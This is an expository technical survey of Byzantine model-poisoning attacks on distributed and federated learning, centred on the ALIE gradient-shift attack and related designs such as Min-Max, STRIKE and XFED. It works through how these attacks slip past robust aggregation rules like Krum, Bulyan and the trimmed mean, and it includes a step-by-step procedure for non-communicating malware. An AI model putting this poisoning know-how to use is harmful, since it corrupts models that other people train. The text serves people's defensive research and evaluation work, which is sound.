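Later experimenters have mostly chosen z by hand. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) sets it to 1.5 with 30% Byzantine workers, although for a large number of workers the formulas give only 0.84 or 0.57. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) finds the shift through an extensive grid search. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that the computed value was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, where the clients are typically a few institutions, and uses about 1 instead. This can happen with the corrected formula. If one of five workers is corrupted,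 two of the four honest values must lie beyond the shift, so z_max is zero.

The repository *byzantine gas* departs further from the original attack. It fixes z at 1.5 but multiplies it by each parameter's variance instead of its standard deviation. Where the standard deviation is 0.01, the variance is 0.0001, so the colluders shift the parameter by 0.015σ instead of 1.5σ. A defence that "withstands ALIE" in one paper may therefore have been tested against a far weaker attack than a defence that fails in another.

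### Why the shift does harm without pointing uphill

The colluders do not need to know which direction would raise the loss. Write σ for the vector of all the standard deviations. If the server follows μ + zσ, the inner product of its update with the true gradient is

μ · (μ + zσ) = ‖μ‖² + z · Σ μ_jσ_j.

Every σ_j is positive, but the μ_j have both signs, so the terms of the sum tend to cancel. When they do, the inner product stays positive, and a small enough step still lowers the loss. The inner-product attack is designed to make the inner product negative.

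ALIE does its damage over many rounds, because the colluders' shift has the same sign every time. Mini-batch noise largely cancels, since it pushes a parameter up in one round and down in another. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, describe such perturbations as small in any single round but able to accumulate over time, because the noise in honest gradients masks them.

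A model with one parameter shows where the drift ends. Let the loss be (h/2)(x − x*)², where x* is the best value and h measures how sharply the loss curves around it. The true gradient is h(x − x*). If the server adds zσ to it in every round, training comes to rest where the two cancel, at

x = x* − zσ/h,

and the loss there exceeds the minimum by z²σ²/(2h). With σ = 1 and h = 0.1, a shift of half a standard deviation moves the resting point by 5 and adds 1.25 to the loss. The learning rate appears in neither expression. A smaller one reduces the effect of ordinary noise, but here it only makes the model drift more slowly to the same wrong place. The displacement is largest where the loss is flattest, because there the honest gradient pulls back most weakly.

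Baruch and colleagues measured the effect on real networks by shifting every worker's parameters, honest or not, and letting the server take the plain average. This shifted the server's result by the full zσ_j in every coordinate, as if the colluders had complete control of a robust rule's output. The MNIST network had about 80,000 parameters and the CIFAR-10 network about a million. The table gives the highest test accuracy each network reached during training, in percent.

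| Dataset | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

Shifting gradients by half a standard deviation cut accuracy by more than half on CIFAR-10 and by seven points on MNIST. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider spread of honest gradients on CIFAR-10, the harder task, which makes each standard deviation a larger shift.

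If the server averages gradients and only some workers are corrupted, the honest workers dilute the shift. When 12 of 51 workers colluded and shifted their gradients by 1.5σ, the average moved by about 0.35σ, which had only a minor effect on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the workers shifting theirs by 1σ moved the average by 0.2σ and reduced accuracy by 28% of its original value. So even a shift within the corrected formula's limit can do serious damage on a harder task like CIFAR-10, provided it reaches the update.

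The experiment shows that an error of this size in every step is harmful. It has no control in which the shift changes sign at random from round to round, so it cannot separate the effect of the steady direction from the effect of a larger error.

### When honest gradients are not normal

Baruch and colleagues reason that the workers' parameters are normal because they are independent and identically distributed, but that alone does not imply normality. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent examples is approximately normal if their variance is finite and the batch is large enough.

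Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise in neural networks is close to normally distributed. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, found it to be heavy-tailed in every setting they tried, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the same for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with larger batches. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, argue that the variance is finite and that the heavy tails may come from batches too small for the central limit theorem to apply. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found no heavy tails in its image-classification tasks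 when the models were newly initialised.

Batch size and the stage of training probably explain part of the disagreement. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) cites tests in which the noise looked normally distributed early in training with batches above 256, but not in general. Baruch and colleagues used batches of 83 in their MNIST experiments, so the normal distribution was at best a rough approximation of the noise there.

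The attack needs only enough honest values to lie beyond the shift, and heavy tails usually reduce the number that do. A few extreme values inflate σ_j while most of the others stay close to the mean. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails but finite variance, puts 29% of values more than 0.36σ above the mean, compared with 36% for the normal distribution. With this t distribution, the corrected z_max would fall from 0.36 to 0.23 for 12 colluders among 51 workers, and from 1.43 to 1.10 for 24 among 50. The colluders can then shift the gradient by fewer standard deviations, though σ_j itself may be larger. If the variance were infinite, the standard deviation they measure would depend mainly on the most extreme gradient in their sample, so a fixed z would produce a shift of a different size in each round.

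Correlation between coordinates matters less for the median, which the server computes one coordinate at a time. It affects only the extent to which the colluders control, or fail to control, coordinates together, and the number they can expect to control stays the same.

Skewed distributions are a bigger problem for the formula because the direction of the shift then matters. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a value with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5, its standard deviation is 0.87 and its median is about 1.26, so a server that uses the median underestimates the mean by 0.28σ even without an attack. If 12 colluders join 39 honest workers who draw from this distribution, they can hold the median at about 0.39σ below the mean by pushing down. However far they push up, they can raise it only to about 0.11σ below the mean, which is closer to the correct value than it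 was without them. Colluders who add zσ_j in every coordinate regardless of skew will therefore move the median closer to the mean in some coordinates.

Attackers who know how the honest gradients are skewed can exploit it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, trained for 200 rounds without an attack, and plotted the gradients from six randomly chosen rounds. A dense group of honest gradients lay to one side of the honest mean. Their attack, STRIKE, searches for this group in the direction from the mean to the coordinate-wise median, since the densest region of a skewed distribution usually lies on that side. It selects the n − 2m honest gradients furthest in this direction and places the Byzantine gradients among them, keeping the distance from each Byzantine gradient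 to any member of the group within the largest distance between two members. A rule that favours dense clusters then tends to discard the honest gradients on the other side, which the model needs to learn from unusual data.

Liu and colleagues report that STRIKE improved on the best earlier attack by 57.84% against a defence called DnC, in a test on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST with 20% Byzantine clients. But the attacker must see the honest workers' gradients to find the dense group, whereas ALIE needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate.

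## What the attackers need to know and share

Honest workers send their gradients only to the server, so colluders who see only their own gradients must estimate the statistics that ALIE uses. Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as "full" or "partial", but define these labels differently. In *SecureAFL* (2026), both kinds of attacker know the server's defence, but only the one with full knowledge sees the honest workers' updates. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), neither kind knows the server's side. In *PDLRecover* (2025), full knowledge includes the aggregation rule. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), an attacker with partial knowledge knows how many honest workers there are but not what they send.

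For ALIE, the inner-product attack and three later designs, the table lists separately whether an attacker knows each of four things: the honest workers' current gradients, the distribution of their data, the server's aggregation rule, and the gradients of fellow attackers. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored attacks to particular aggregation rules. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed Min-Max and Min-Sum for servers that keep their rule secret. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, designed an attack for malicious workers that never communicate with one another.

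| Attack | Honest workers' gradients | Data like the honest workers' | Server's rule | Fellow attackers' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | not needed | needed | not needed | needed |
| Inner-product | needed, or an estimate | only for the estimate | needed to choose the size | only for the estimate |
| Fang, partial knowledge | not needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum | optional | needed if honest gradients are unknown | not needed | needed if honest gradients are unknown |
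| XFED | not needed | needed | not needed | not needed |

Attackers using ALIE also need to know n and m. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a version of the inner-product attack that reverses an estimate of the honest update.

### Estimating the honest spread from a few workers

If all workers draw their data from the same distribution, gradients that the colluders compute honestly are a random sample from the same distribution as the honest workers' gradients. Baruch and colleagues write that relying on this sample works when the attacker controls a "representative portion" of the workers, and a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked what that phrase meant.

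The colluders' estimates improve gradually as their number grows, with no threshold at which the sample becomes representative. With k colluders and normally distributed gradients, the standard error is σ_j/√k for the mean and about σ_j/√(2(k − 1)) for the standard deviation. The standard errors for the mean and standard deviation are about 0.29σ_j and 0.2σ_j with twelve colluders, 0.58σ_j and 0.46σ_j with three, and 0.71σ_j and 0.60σ_j with two. Such small groups also underestimate the standard deviation, on average by 11% with three colluders and 20% with two.

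These errors are large compared with the attack's shifts. For 12 colluders among 51 workers, the corrected formula gives a shift of 0.36σ, so in any one round about 12% of the coordinates land on the wrong side of the true mean. In the earlier example with two colluders among seven workers, the shift was 0.25σ, and 39% of the coordinates would land on the wrong side if those two had to rely on their own gradients.

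The errors matter less over many rounds because, if each round uses fresh examples, they largely cancel while the shift accumulates. After 100 rounds with a constant σ, the 12 colluders' shifts add up to about 35σ and their errors to about 3σ. For the two colluders, the totals are about 20σ and 7σ, so even they push mostly in the intended direction.

Colluders can also compute more gradients than they send. In the MNIST experiments of Baruch and colleagues, each worker held about 1,176 images and used batches of 83. A single worker could have computed gradients on 14 separate batches and estimated the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients about as precisely as 12 colluders with one batch each. But its error would largely repeat from round to round because it would be reusing the same images.

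When data are heterogeneous, colluders with unusual data misjudge the mean in the same direction each time, and if their data resemble one another, they also underestimate the spread. But heterogeneity also widens the spread of honest gradients, which gives the colluders more room to hide. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr divided MNIST and a dataset of shopping records more unevenly among the workers, attackers who saw only their own workers' gradients did more damage. Fang and colleagues found the same trend on MNIST for the median and the trimmed mean, but error rates also rose without attackers, so the attack explains only part of the trend.

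### What the attackers in the experiments knew

Baruch and colleagues write in their abstract that previous attack models assumed omniscient attackers. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that they did not say whether the 12 attackers in their evaluation were omniscient. If they were, the reviewer wrote, the paper would have nothing to support its claim of a non-omniscient attack. The meta-reviewer also asked for a detailed clarification of the threat model.

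The preprint's description of its experiments does not make clear whether the attackers used estimates or exact figures. Its pseudocode takes only the corrupted workers' parameters as input, and the margin left for estimation errors would be unnecessary with exact figures. Both details suggest that the attackers used estimates, but the experimental code may have worked differently.

Later papers often describe ALIE as an omniscient attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that it assumes complete knowledge of the honest gradients, although they also test it without that knowledge. Mouri and colleagues write in their appendix that the attacker can observe all honest updates, but say that it sees only the compromised workers' updates in their main comparison. *SecureAFL* uses attackers with full knowledge to make the test of its defence harder. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *FedReview*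 that such attackers can be realistic, because workers may send their updates unencrypted or encrypt them all with one shared key.

Testing a defence against omniscient attackers is useful, but it may overstate the damage ordinary colluders can do. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured the difference with 20% of the workers malicious. For CIFAR-10, they used 50 workers with identically distributed data. For FEMNIST, they drew 60 of 3,400 people per round, each with their own handwriting. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ALIE removed, averaged over three runs.

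| Rule | CIFAR-10, honest gradients known | CIFAR-10, unknown | FEMNIST, known | FEMNIST, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 9.9 | 18.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.5 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| Bulyan | 33.8 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 22.8 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Median | 20.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 5.8 |

On CIFAR-10, attackers who had to estimate the honest statistics were 4% to 15% less effective than attackers with exact statistics under the four aggregation rules other than Krum. Under Krum, they were more effective. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute smaller reversals of this kind to random differences between training runs. On FEMNIST, the reduction under the same four rules was between a quarter and a half. Colluders can therefore estimate the spread from their own workers well when data are identically distributed, but less well when every worker's data are different.

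### What it helps to know about the rule

To use the attacks of Fang and colleagues, the attackers must know the server's aggregation rule. For each parameter, they determine whether it would rise or fall without them and push it the other way as far as the rule allows. Against the median and the trimmed mean, omniscient attackers send values beyond the highest or lowest honest value. Attackers with partial knowledge estimate the direction from their own workers and send values three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean. With 80 honest workers and normally distributed values, a value three standard deviations from the mean lies beyond all the honest ones with 90% probability.

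Such values lie outside the honest spread, so the trimmed mean removes them. With 20 attackers among 100 workers, however, it also removes the 20 honest values at the opposite end, and the average of the remaining 60 moves by about 0.42σ. Knowing the direction therefore matters much more to the attackers than knowing σ_j precisely. In one test on MNIST, attackers who controlled a fifth of the workers guessed the direction correctly for 72% of the parameters with 50 workers and 76% with 100.

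To attack Krum, the attackers test their vector before sending it. They form a vector that takes a large step in the wrong direction and run Krum on it together with the results they computed honestly. If Krum does not select the vector, they halve the step and try again. If even a tiny step fails, they add more copies of the vector.

Fang and colleagues compared attacks with partial and full knowledge, with 20 of 100 workers compromised and moderately heterogeneous data. For a neural network on MNIST, Krum's error rate rose from 11% to 75% with partial knowledge and 77% with full knowledge. The median's error rate rose from 6% to 28% and 32%, respectively, and the trimmed mean's rose from 6% to 14% and 23%. The gap between partial and full knowledge was widest for logistic regression, a simpler model, under the trimmed mean. Its error rate rose from 12% to 23% with partial knowledge and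 52% with full knowledge. On three other datasets, the gap never exceeded eight percentage points.

Attackers who assume the wrong aggregation rule do worse. The attack designed for the trimmed mean raised the median's error from 13% to 20% but left Krum's at 14%. The attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12% to 15%.

Min-Max and Min-Sum avoid this problem by using only the distances between gradients. The attackers start from the average of the honest gradients they know, or of their own workers' honest gradients, and move away from it in a fixed direction. They may move against the average itself, against its signs, or against the vector of standard deviations, which is ALIE's direction. They then search for the longest step for which the resulting vector g* still satisfies

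Min-Max: max_i ‖g* − g_i‖ ≤ max_{i,k} ‖g_i − g_k‖,

Min-Sum: Σ_i ‖g* − g_i‖² ≤ max_i Σ_k ‖g_i − g_k‖²,

where g_i and g_k run over the known honest gradients. In the first case, g* may be no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. In the second, its total squared distance from the honest gradients may not exceed that of the most remote honest gradient.

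By a rough calculation, these steps are about two to four times as long as ALIE's when 10 of 50 workers are attackers. If the noise is independent across many coordinates, the squared distance between two honest gradients is close to 2V. A vector z standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate has a squared distance of about (1 + z²)V from each honest gradient. Both conditions therefore allow z to reach about 1, whereas the two versions of ALIE's formula give 0.47 and 0.25.

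In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Min-Max attackers who could not see the honest gradients lowered accuracy by 34.1 points under the median and 38.7 under the trimmed mean, about twice as much as ALIE. Seeing the honest gradients increased the losses only slightly, to 34.7 and 41.6 points. Knowing the aggregation rule helped more in some cases. Under Krum, attackers who knew the rule but saw only their own gradients lowered accuracy by 43.1 points, compared with 30.2 for the better of the two attacks that don't require knowing the rule, but under the median this knowledge gave no advantage.

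Even an attacker with full knowledge gains little when honest updates vary little. Zheng and colleagues let each worker train for five passes through its own data before replying, and found Min-Max ineffective even against plain averaging. When Min-Max moves against the average, it sends −λ times the average honest update. On the shopping data, λ stayed between −1 and 2, but an attack of this form needed λ above 2 to be effective. By the calculation above, λ is roughly the square root of the variance-to-norm ratio minus 1, so λ below 2 means a ratio below about 9.

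### Attackers who never communicate

Mouri and colleagues argue that sharing gradients is the least realistic requirement. They take 20% as the usual fraction of attackers, which in a system with a million phones means coordinating 200,000 devices. The attackers would need a central command server, and phones would join and leave unpredictably. A firewall might detect the server's traffic, and losing the server would end the attack. If the workers were hospitals or companies, the attackers would have to break into several monitored networks and maintain communication between them.

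XFED replaces this communication with information that every worker already receives, namely the global model that the server sends out in each round. Malware on each device works alone:

1. It trains on the device's own data, as an honest worker would.
2. For each parameter, it looks at the changes in the global model over the last eight rounds. It takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores extreme values.
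3. It uses the length of the resulting vector as the size of its shift.
4. It moves its honest result by that distance in a harmful direction and sends it to the server.

The reasoning is that the global model takes larger steps when honest updates are larger or more varied. The size of these steps gives the attackers a usable scale but a poor estimate of the honest spread. If a server averages the updates of 100 honest workers, the sampling noise in a global step has a standard deviation of only σ/10, where σ is the standard deviation for one worker. Four median absolute deviations of that noise come to about 0.27σ, so the attackers choose a cautious shift where sampling noise dominates.

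The more effective version of XFED shifts in the opposite direction to the worker's own result. The paper defines this result as the full list of new parameters, so the shift points towards a model in which every parameter is zero. All workers start the round from the same global model, so the attackers push in nearly the same direction without exchanging messages.

Mouri and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, with 20% of the workers malicious by default. They report bypassing eight defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The other five are clipped clustering, which shortens long updates and averages the larger of two groups; SignGuard, which groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries; FLAME, which drops updates far from the global model; FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns; and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to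 workers whose updates are very similar. A ninth defence, FLTrust, compares each update with a gradient that the server computes on a small trusted dataset. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the last tenth of training.

| Defence | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, ALIE | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 8.0 | 26.1 | 18.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 51.2 | 38.6 |
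| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 7.7 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 4.6 | 63.2 | 6.6 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 5.3 | 28.4 | 4.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 11.3 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 9.7 | 29.9 | 8.3 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 2.5 | 53.6 | 10.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Only FLTrust contained XFED on both datasets. XFED's lead over ALIE is much smaller against the older rules than against most of the newer defences. On MNIST, the attack of Fang and colleagues did more damage than XFED under the median (14.3 points) and the trimmed mean (21.3 points). Under plain averaging, XFED removed 81 points and ALIE removed 5. Plain averaging filters nothing, so much of XFED's advantage must come from more harmful updates rather than better concealment.

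The results show that attackers don't need to communicate, but the argument that collusion is impractical is weaker. Like colluding attacks, XFED requires the attacker to infect a large share of the devices, and malware that can rewrite a phone's updates could probably also open a connection. Instead of infecting devices, an attacker can register fake workers and run them all on one machine, where they can share gradients without any network traffic between devices. Mouri and colleagues reply that servers can check whether their clients are genuine, but this helps only if the servers run such checks.

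ALIE itself may also need less communication than they suppose. They rule out its direction for isolated attackers because calculating a standard deviation takes several updates, but a worker can produce several updates by computing gradients on different batches of its own data. If all workers' data are alike, this gives it both the mean and the standard deviation. On phones with very different data, it would miss the spread caused by differences between users.

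## Why outlier-rejecting rules keep or select the shifted gradients

If 12 of 51 workers shift their gradients by zσ_j in every coordinate j and the server takes a plain average, the update moves by 12/51 of the shift, or about 0.24zσ_j. When the shift is within the honest spread, a rule that discards outliers usually increases this movement. Most of the values it discards are honest, many of them on the side opposite the shift, so the colluders' share of the remaining values rises.

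A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues asked whether there is a simple way to tell when the attack breaks a given defence. For idealised workers, simple arithmetic can answer this. The calculations below assume 39 honest workers with independent, normally distributed coordinates, and 12 colluders who know μ_j and σ_j exactly and all send μ_j + zσ_j. Real gradients have correlated coordinates and may have heavy tails, so the calculations illustrate how each rule works but do not predict the result for a particular network.

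### Trimmed mean

Baruch and colleagues tested a version of the trimmed mean that keeps the n − 2m values nearest the median, here 27 of 51. If z = 1 and all values are measured from the honest mean, the server does the following in a typical coordinate.

1. It finds the median of all 51 values. The colluders' 12 values lie above most of the honest ones, so the median is an honest value at about 0.39σ.
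2. It ranks the values by their distance from 0.39σ. The colluders' values are 0.61σ away. About 17 honest values, between −0.22σ and 1σ, are closer.
3. It fills its 27 places with those 17 honest values and 10 of the 12 copies.
4. It averages them. The 17 honest values have a mean of 0.34σ, so the output is just under 0.6σ.

The rule has discarded 2 copies and 22 honest values, and 16 of those honest values were on the low side and would have pulled the average back down. The median varies by chance, and fewer copies survive when it is lower. On average, eight or nine copies survive and the output moves by about 0.5σ, more than twice as far as a plain average would.

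The rule amplifies smaller shifts even more. At z = 0.36, the limit from the corrected formula, it keeps all 12 copies, and the output moves by about 0.32σ, compared with 0.08σ for the plain average. At z = 1.5, the copies are 1.1σ from the median and about 27 honest values are closer, so the rule keeps only two copies on average. The output moves by about 0.35σ, the same as for the plain average. The most harmful shift against this rule is therefore near 1σ.

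The other two variants also amplify a 1σ shift, though slightly less. Keeping the 39 values nearest to the median retains all 12 copies and moves the output by 0.49σ. Removing the 12 largest and 12 smallest values retains about six copies and moves it by 0.39σ.

Baruch and colleagues count a 2016 clustering defence by Shen and colleagues as another kind of trimmed mean. In each coordinate, the server divides the values into two clusters and discards the smaller one if the centres are too far apart. When the values are normally distributed and there is no attack, the centres are already about 1.60σ apart, and 12 identical malicious values at 1σ increase this only to about 1.65σ. A threshold low enough to detect the attack would therefore also be exceeded when all workers are honest. If the server did discard the smaller cluster during the attack, it would remove about 21 honest values from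 the low side and leave an average of about 0.9σ.

### Krum

Krum compares whole vectors, so the distances it measures combine differences across many coordinates. An honest gradient differs from the mean by about σ_j in a typical coordinate, and the squares of these differences add up to about V. With 80,000 independent coordinates of equal variance, this sum varies by only about half a percent between workers. Every honest gradient therefore lies about √V from the mean, and none lies near it. Baruch and colleagues make the weaker point that even the best worker will have some parameters far from the mean.

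A vector shifted by zσ_j in every coordinate lies z√V from the mean. With z below 1, it is more central than any honest gradient. The squared distances that Krum adds up are approximately

- 2V between two honest gradients,
- (1 + z²)V between an honest gradient and a shifted one,
- 0 between two identical copies.

Suppose first that a single attacker sends the shifted vector, while the server still allows for m = 12 and so counts the 37 nearest neighbours. The attacker's score is 37(1 + z²)V. When z is below 1, an honest worker's score is 36 · 2V + (1 + z²)V, which is higher, so Krum chooses the shifted vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that only one corrupted worker needs to send the shifted vector to Krum, and that the attacker needs the others only to estimate μ_j and σ_j.

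Identical copies do better still, because each has 11 neighbours at distance zero. A copy then needs only 26 honest neighbours to complete its list of 37, and its score is 26(1 + z²)V. For z of 1 or more, an honest worker's score is 37 · 2V = 74V. At z = 1 the copies win by 52V to 74V. In general, with m identical copies among n workers, Krum chooses a copy as long as

z² < (n − 3) / (n − 2m − 1).

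For 12 copies among 51 workers, the limit is about z = 1.36. For one attacker, the formula gives 1, as above. If the colluders must estimate the mean from 12 gradients, their error adds V/12 to each squared distance and lowers the limit to about 1.33.

When Krum selects a shifted vector with z below 1, the choice is a good one by Krum's own criterion, because that vector is a better estimate of the round's honest mean than any vector an honest worker sent. But the colluders' error points the same way in every round, unlike an honest worker's error, which changes direction each time.

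*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) says that the leeway Krum gives attackers grows with the square root of the number of parameters, d. If every σ_j equals σ, the typical distance √V is σ√d, which is 1,000σ for a model with a million parameters. An attacker can put all of that distance into one coordinate, which Bulyan's trimming is designed to prevent, or spread it evenly at about 1σ per coordinate, as ALIE does.

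Multi-Krum dilutes the copies by averaging them with honest gradients, but its scoring still favours them. At z = 1, the 39 vectors with the lowest scores include all 12 copies and 27 honest gradients. If the server averages these 39 vectors, the output moves by 12/39 of the shift, or 0.31σ.

The calculation does not explain one of the original results. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected their vector on MNIST at z = 1.5 with 12 of 51 workers corrupted. In the idealised case, a copy of the vector scores 84.5V at these settings and an honest worker scores 74V, so Krum should choose an honest gradient. Heavy tails would not change the expected distances, which depend only on the variance. Correlated coordinates would make scores vary more between workers and rounds. Krum could then select a copy in some rounds, but it could also more easily select an honest worker with an unusually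 small deviation.

The program could have produced the result by adding up plain distances instead of the squared distances in the preprint's formula. A copy would then score 26√(1 + z²) and an honest worker 37√2, in units of √V, and the limit on z would rise to about 1.75. Baruch and colleagues do not report in how many rounds Krum chose their vector, although they write in the abstract published with the final paper that the defences consistently select Byzantine workers.

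### Bulyan

Both of Bulyan's steps help the colluders: the repeated Krum selection of 27 vectors and the trimming to three values per coordinate.

When z is below 1, the copies have the lowest scores from the start. Each time a copy moves into the selection set, the remaining copies lose a zero distance from their scores, but even the last one still scores lower than any honest gradient. All 12 copies therefore enter the set before any honest gradient. Their share rises from 24% of the workers to 12/27, or 44%, of the set. Baruch and colleagues give 48%, roughly double the original share.

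In the second step, the set holds 12 copies and 15 honest values in each coordinate, and the median is the 14th of these 27 values in order. The median is a copy whenever at least two of the honest values lie beyond the shift. With z just under 1, this happens in about 71% of coordinates. The three values nearest to the median are then all copies, so the output is exactly what the colluders sent. In most other coordinates the output is close to that value, so the average shift is nearly σ.

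With a larger shift, Krum no longer selects a shifted copy every time. At z = 1.5, its first nine selections are honest. But each selection reduces the number of neighbours Krum counts, which gives more weight to the zero distances among the copies. Krum eventually selects seven copies along with 20 honest vectors. The copies are rarely the median of this set, but they raise it to an honest value at about 0.45σ.

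The table shows how far each rule's output moves from the honest mean under these assumptions, in units of σ.

| Rule | z = 0.36 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 39 vectors | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Median | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Trimmed mean, 27 nearest to the median | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Bulyan | 0.36 | just under 1 | 0.45 |
| Krum | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |

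A zero means the server uses only honest gradients. In that case Krum still returns a single noisy gradient, but the noise has no fixed direction. Up to z = 1, every robust rule in the table does worse than the plain average.

### The original results

Baruch and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the workers corrupted and z = 1. They report the damage as percentage falls in accuracy. These must be relative to the 59.6% accuracy without an attack, since a fall of 66 percentage points for Krum would take accuracy below zero. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for ten colluders among 51 workers.

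| Rule | Relative fall | Accuracy left | Calculated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | 0.4σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | 0.7σ |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 1σ |

The calculation ranks the rules correctly, and the sizes of the calculated shifts can be checked against the experiment in which every worker shifted its parameters. In that experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.4% with a shift of 0.5σ and 20.9% with a shift of 1σ. Krum's accuracy of about 20% is consistent with the server following the colluders in nearly every round. Bulyan's accuracy corresponds to a shift of about 0.5σ, which is smaller than calculated. The comparison is rough because Krum and Bulyan use few of the honest gradients and would probably lose some accuracy even without an attack.

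On MNIST, with 12 of 51 workers corrupted and z = 1.5, Krum again did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and the plain average did best. Baruch and colleagues attribute this order to how much each rule dilutes the shifted gradients with honest ones. Krum uses a single vector, Bulyan selects a set with a higher share of colluders than the original group, and the trimmed mean averages the shifted values with many honest ones. The calculation also shows Bulyan's output moving further than the trimmed mean's at this z, but it does not show any shift in Krum's output.

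### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on three models, using small datasets and one fixed setup. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked when the attack breaks a given defence also objected that these experiments were far from enough to validate an attack. Later experiments have varied the setup, but most still use small image datasets.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) used 200 workers and assigned each MNIST digit to a group of 20, which held about 90% of that digit's images. *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) used ten workers with unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data. The table shows test accuracy in percent with 30% of the workers malicious. Each study's second column shows a cruder attack, either label flipping, in which malicious workers train on wrong labels, or noise, in which they replace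 their updates with large random numbers.

| Rule | MNIST, ALIE | MNIST, label flipping | CIFAR-10, ALIE | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.9 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 9.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.8 | 82.1 | 59.0 | 9.6 |
| Median | 79.1 | 82.7 | 49.2 | 71.3 |
| Multi-Krum | not tested | not tested | 38.7 | 72.6 |
| Bulyan | 58.9 | 87.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Krum | 26.6 | 76.2 | not tested | not tested |

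Under ALIE, the rules ranked in the same order on MNIST as in Baruch and colleagues' 2019 results, with Bulyan and Krum losing the most accuracy and the plain average losing the least. The share of malicious workers was above the limit of just under 25% that Bulyan is designed for, and Bulyan's accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs. Parsa and colleagues' proposed defence, which learns a weight for each worker, reached 86.3%, no better than the plain average. With 20% malicious workers and more similar data, the attack had little effect, and all five rules were within two points of one another.

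The cruder attacks also show that the low accuracy under ALIE comes mainly from the shift, although heterogeneous data alone can make robust rules fail. On the same CIFAR-10 data, the median reached 71.3% and Multi-Krum 72.6% when the malicious workers sent noise, which both rules can largely filter out. Under ALIE, their accuracy was 22 and 34 points lower. Similarly, Krum and Bulyan were far more accurate on MNIST under label flipping than under ALIE.

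Multi-Krum's result fits the idea that selection raises the attackers' share. Al-Masri gave it the true number of attackers, three out of ten. If it kept seven vectors, including all three from the attackers, their share rose from 30% to 43%. But these attackers did not coordinate, so they may not have sent the identical copies that lower one another's scores. The rules ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100, where the plain average reached 35.5% and Multi-Krum 20.2%. They also did so in a test with 50 workers, 20 of whom took part in each round, where the plain average reached 61.2% and Multi-Krum 22.5%.

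In December 2025, Tripathi and colleagues found that ALIE had little effect. They call the attack min-max, but its formula, μ − cσ, is ALIE's. Two of the ten workers in each round were malicious, and the CIFAR-10 data differed strongly between workers. The attack lowered the accuracy averaged over all rounds from 55.2% to 51.8% with the trimmed mean, from 48.0% to 45.4% with the median and from 51.7% to 50.8% with Multi-Krum. Krum's accuracy was about 26% with or without the attack, and Bulyan's rose from 39.0% to 41.5% under attack.

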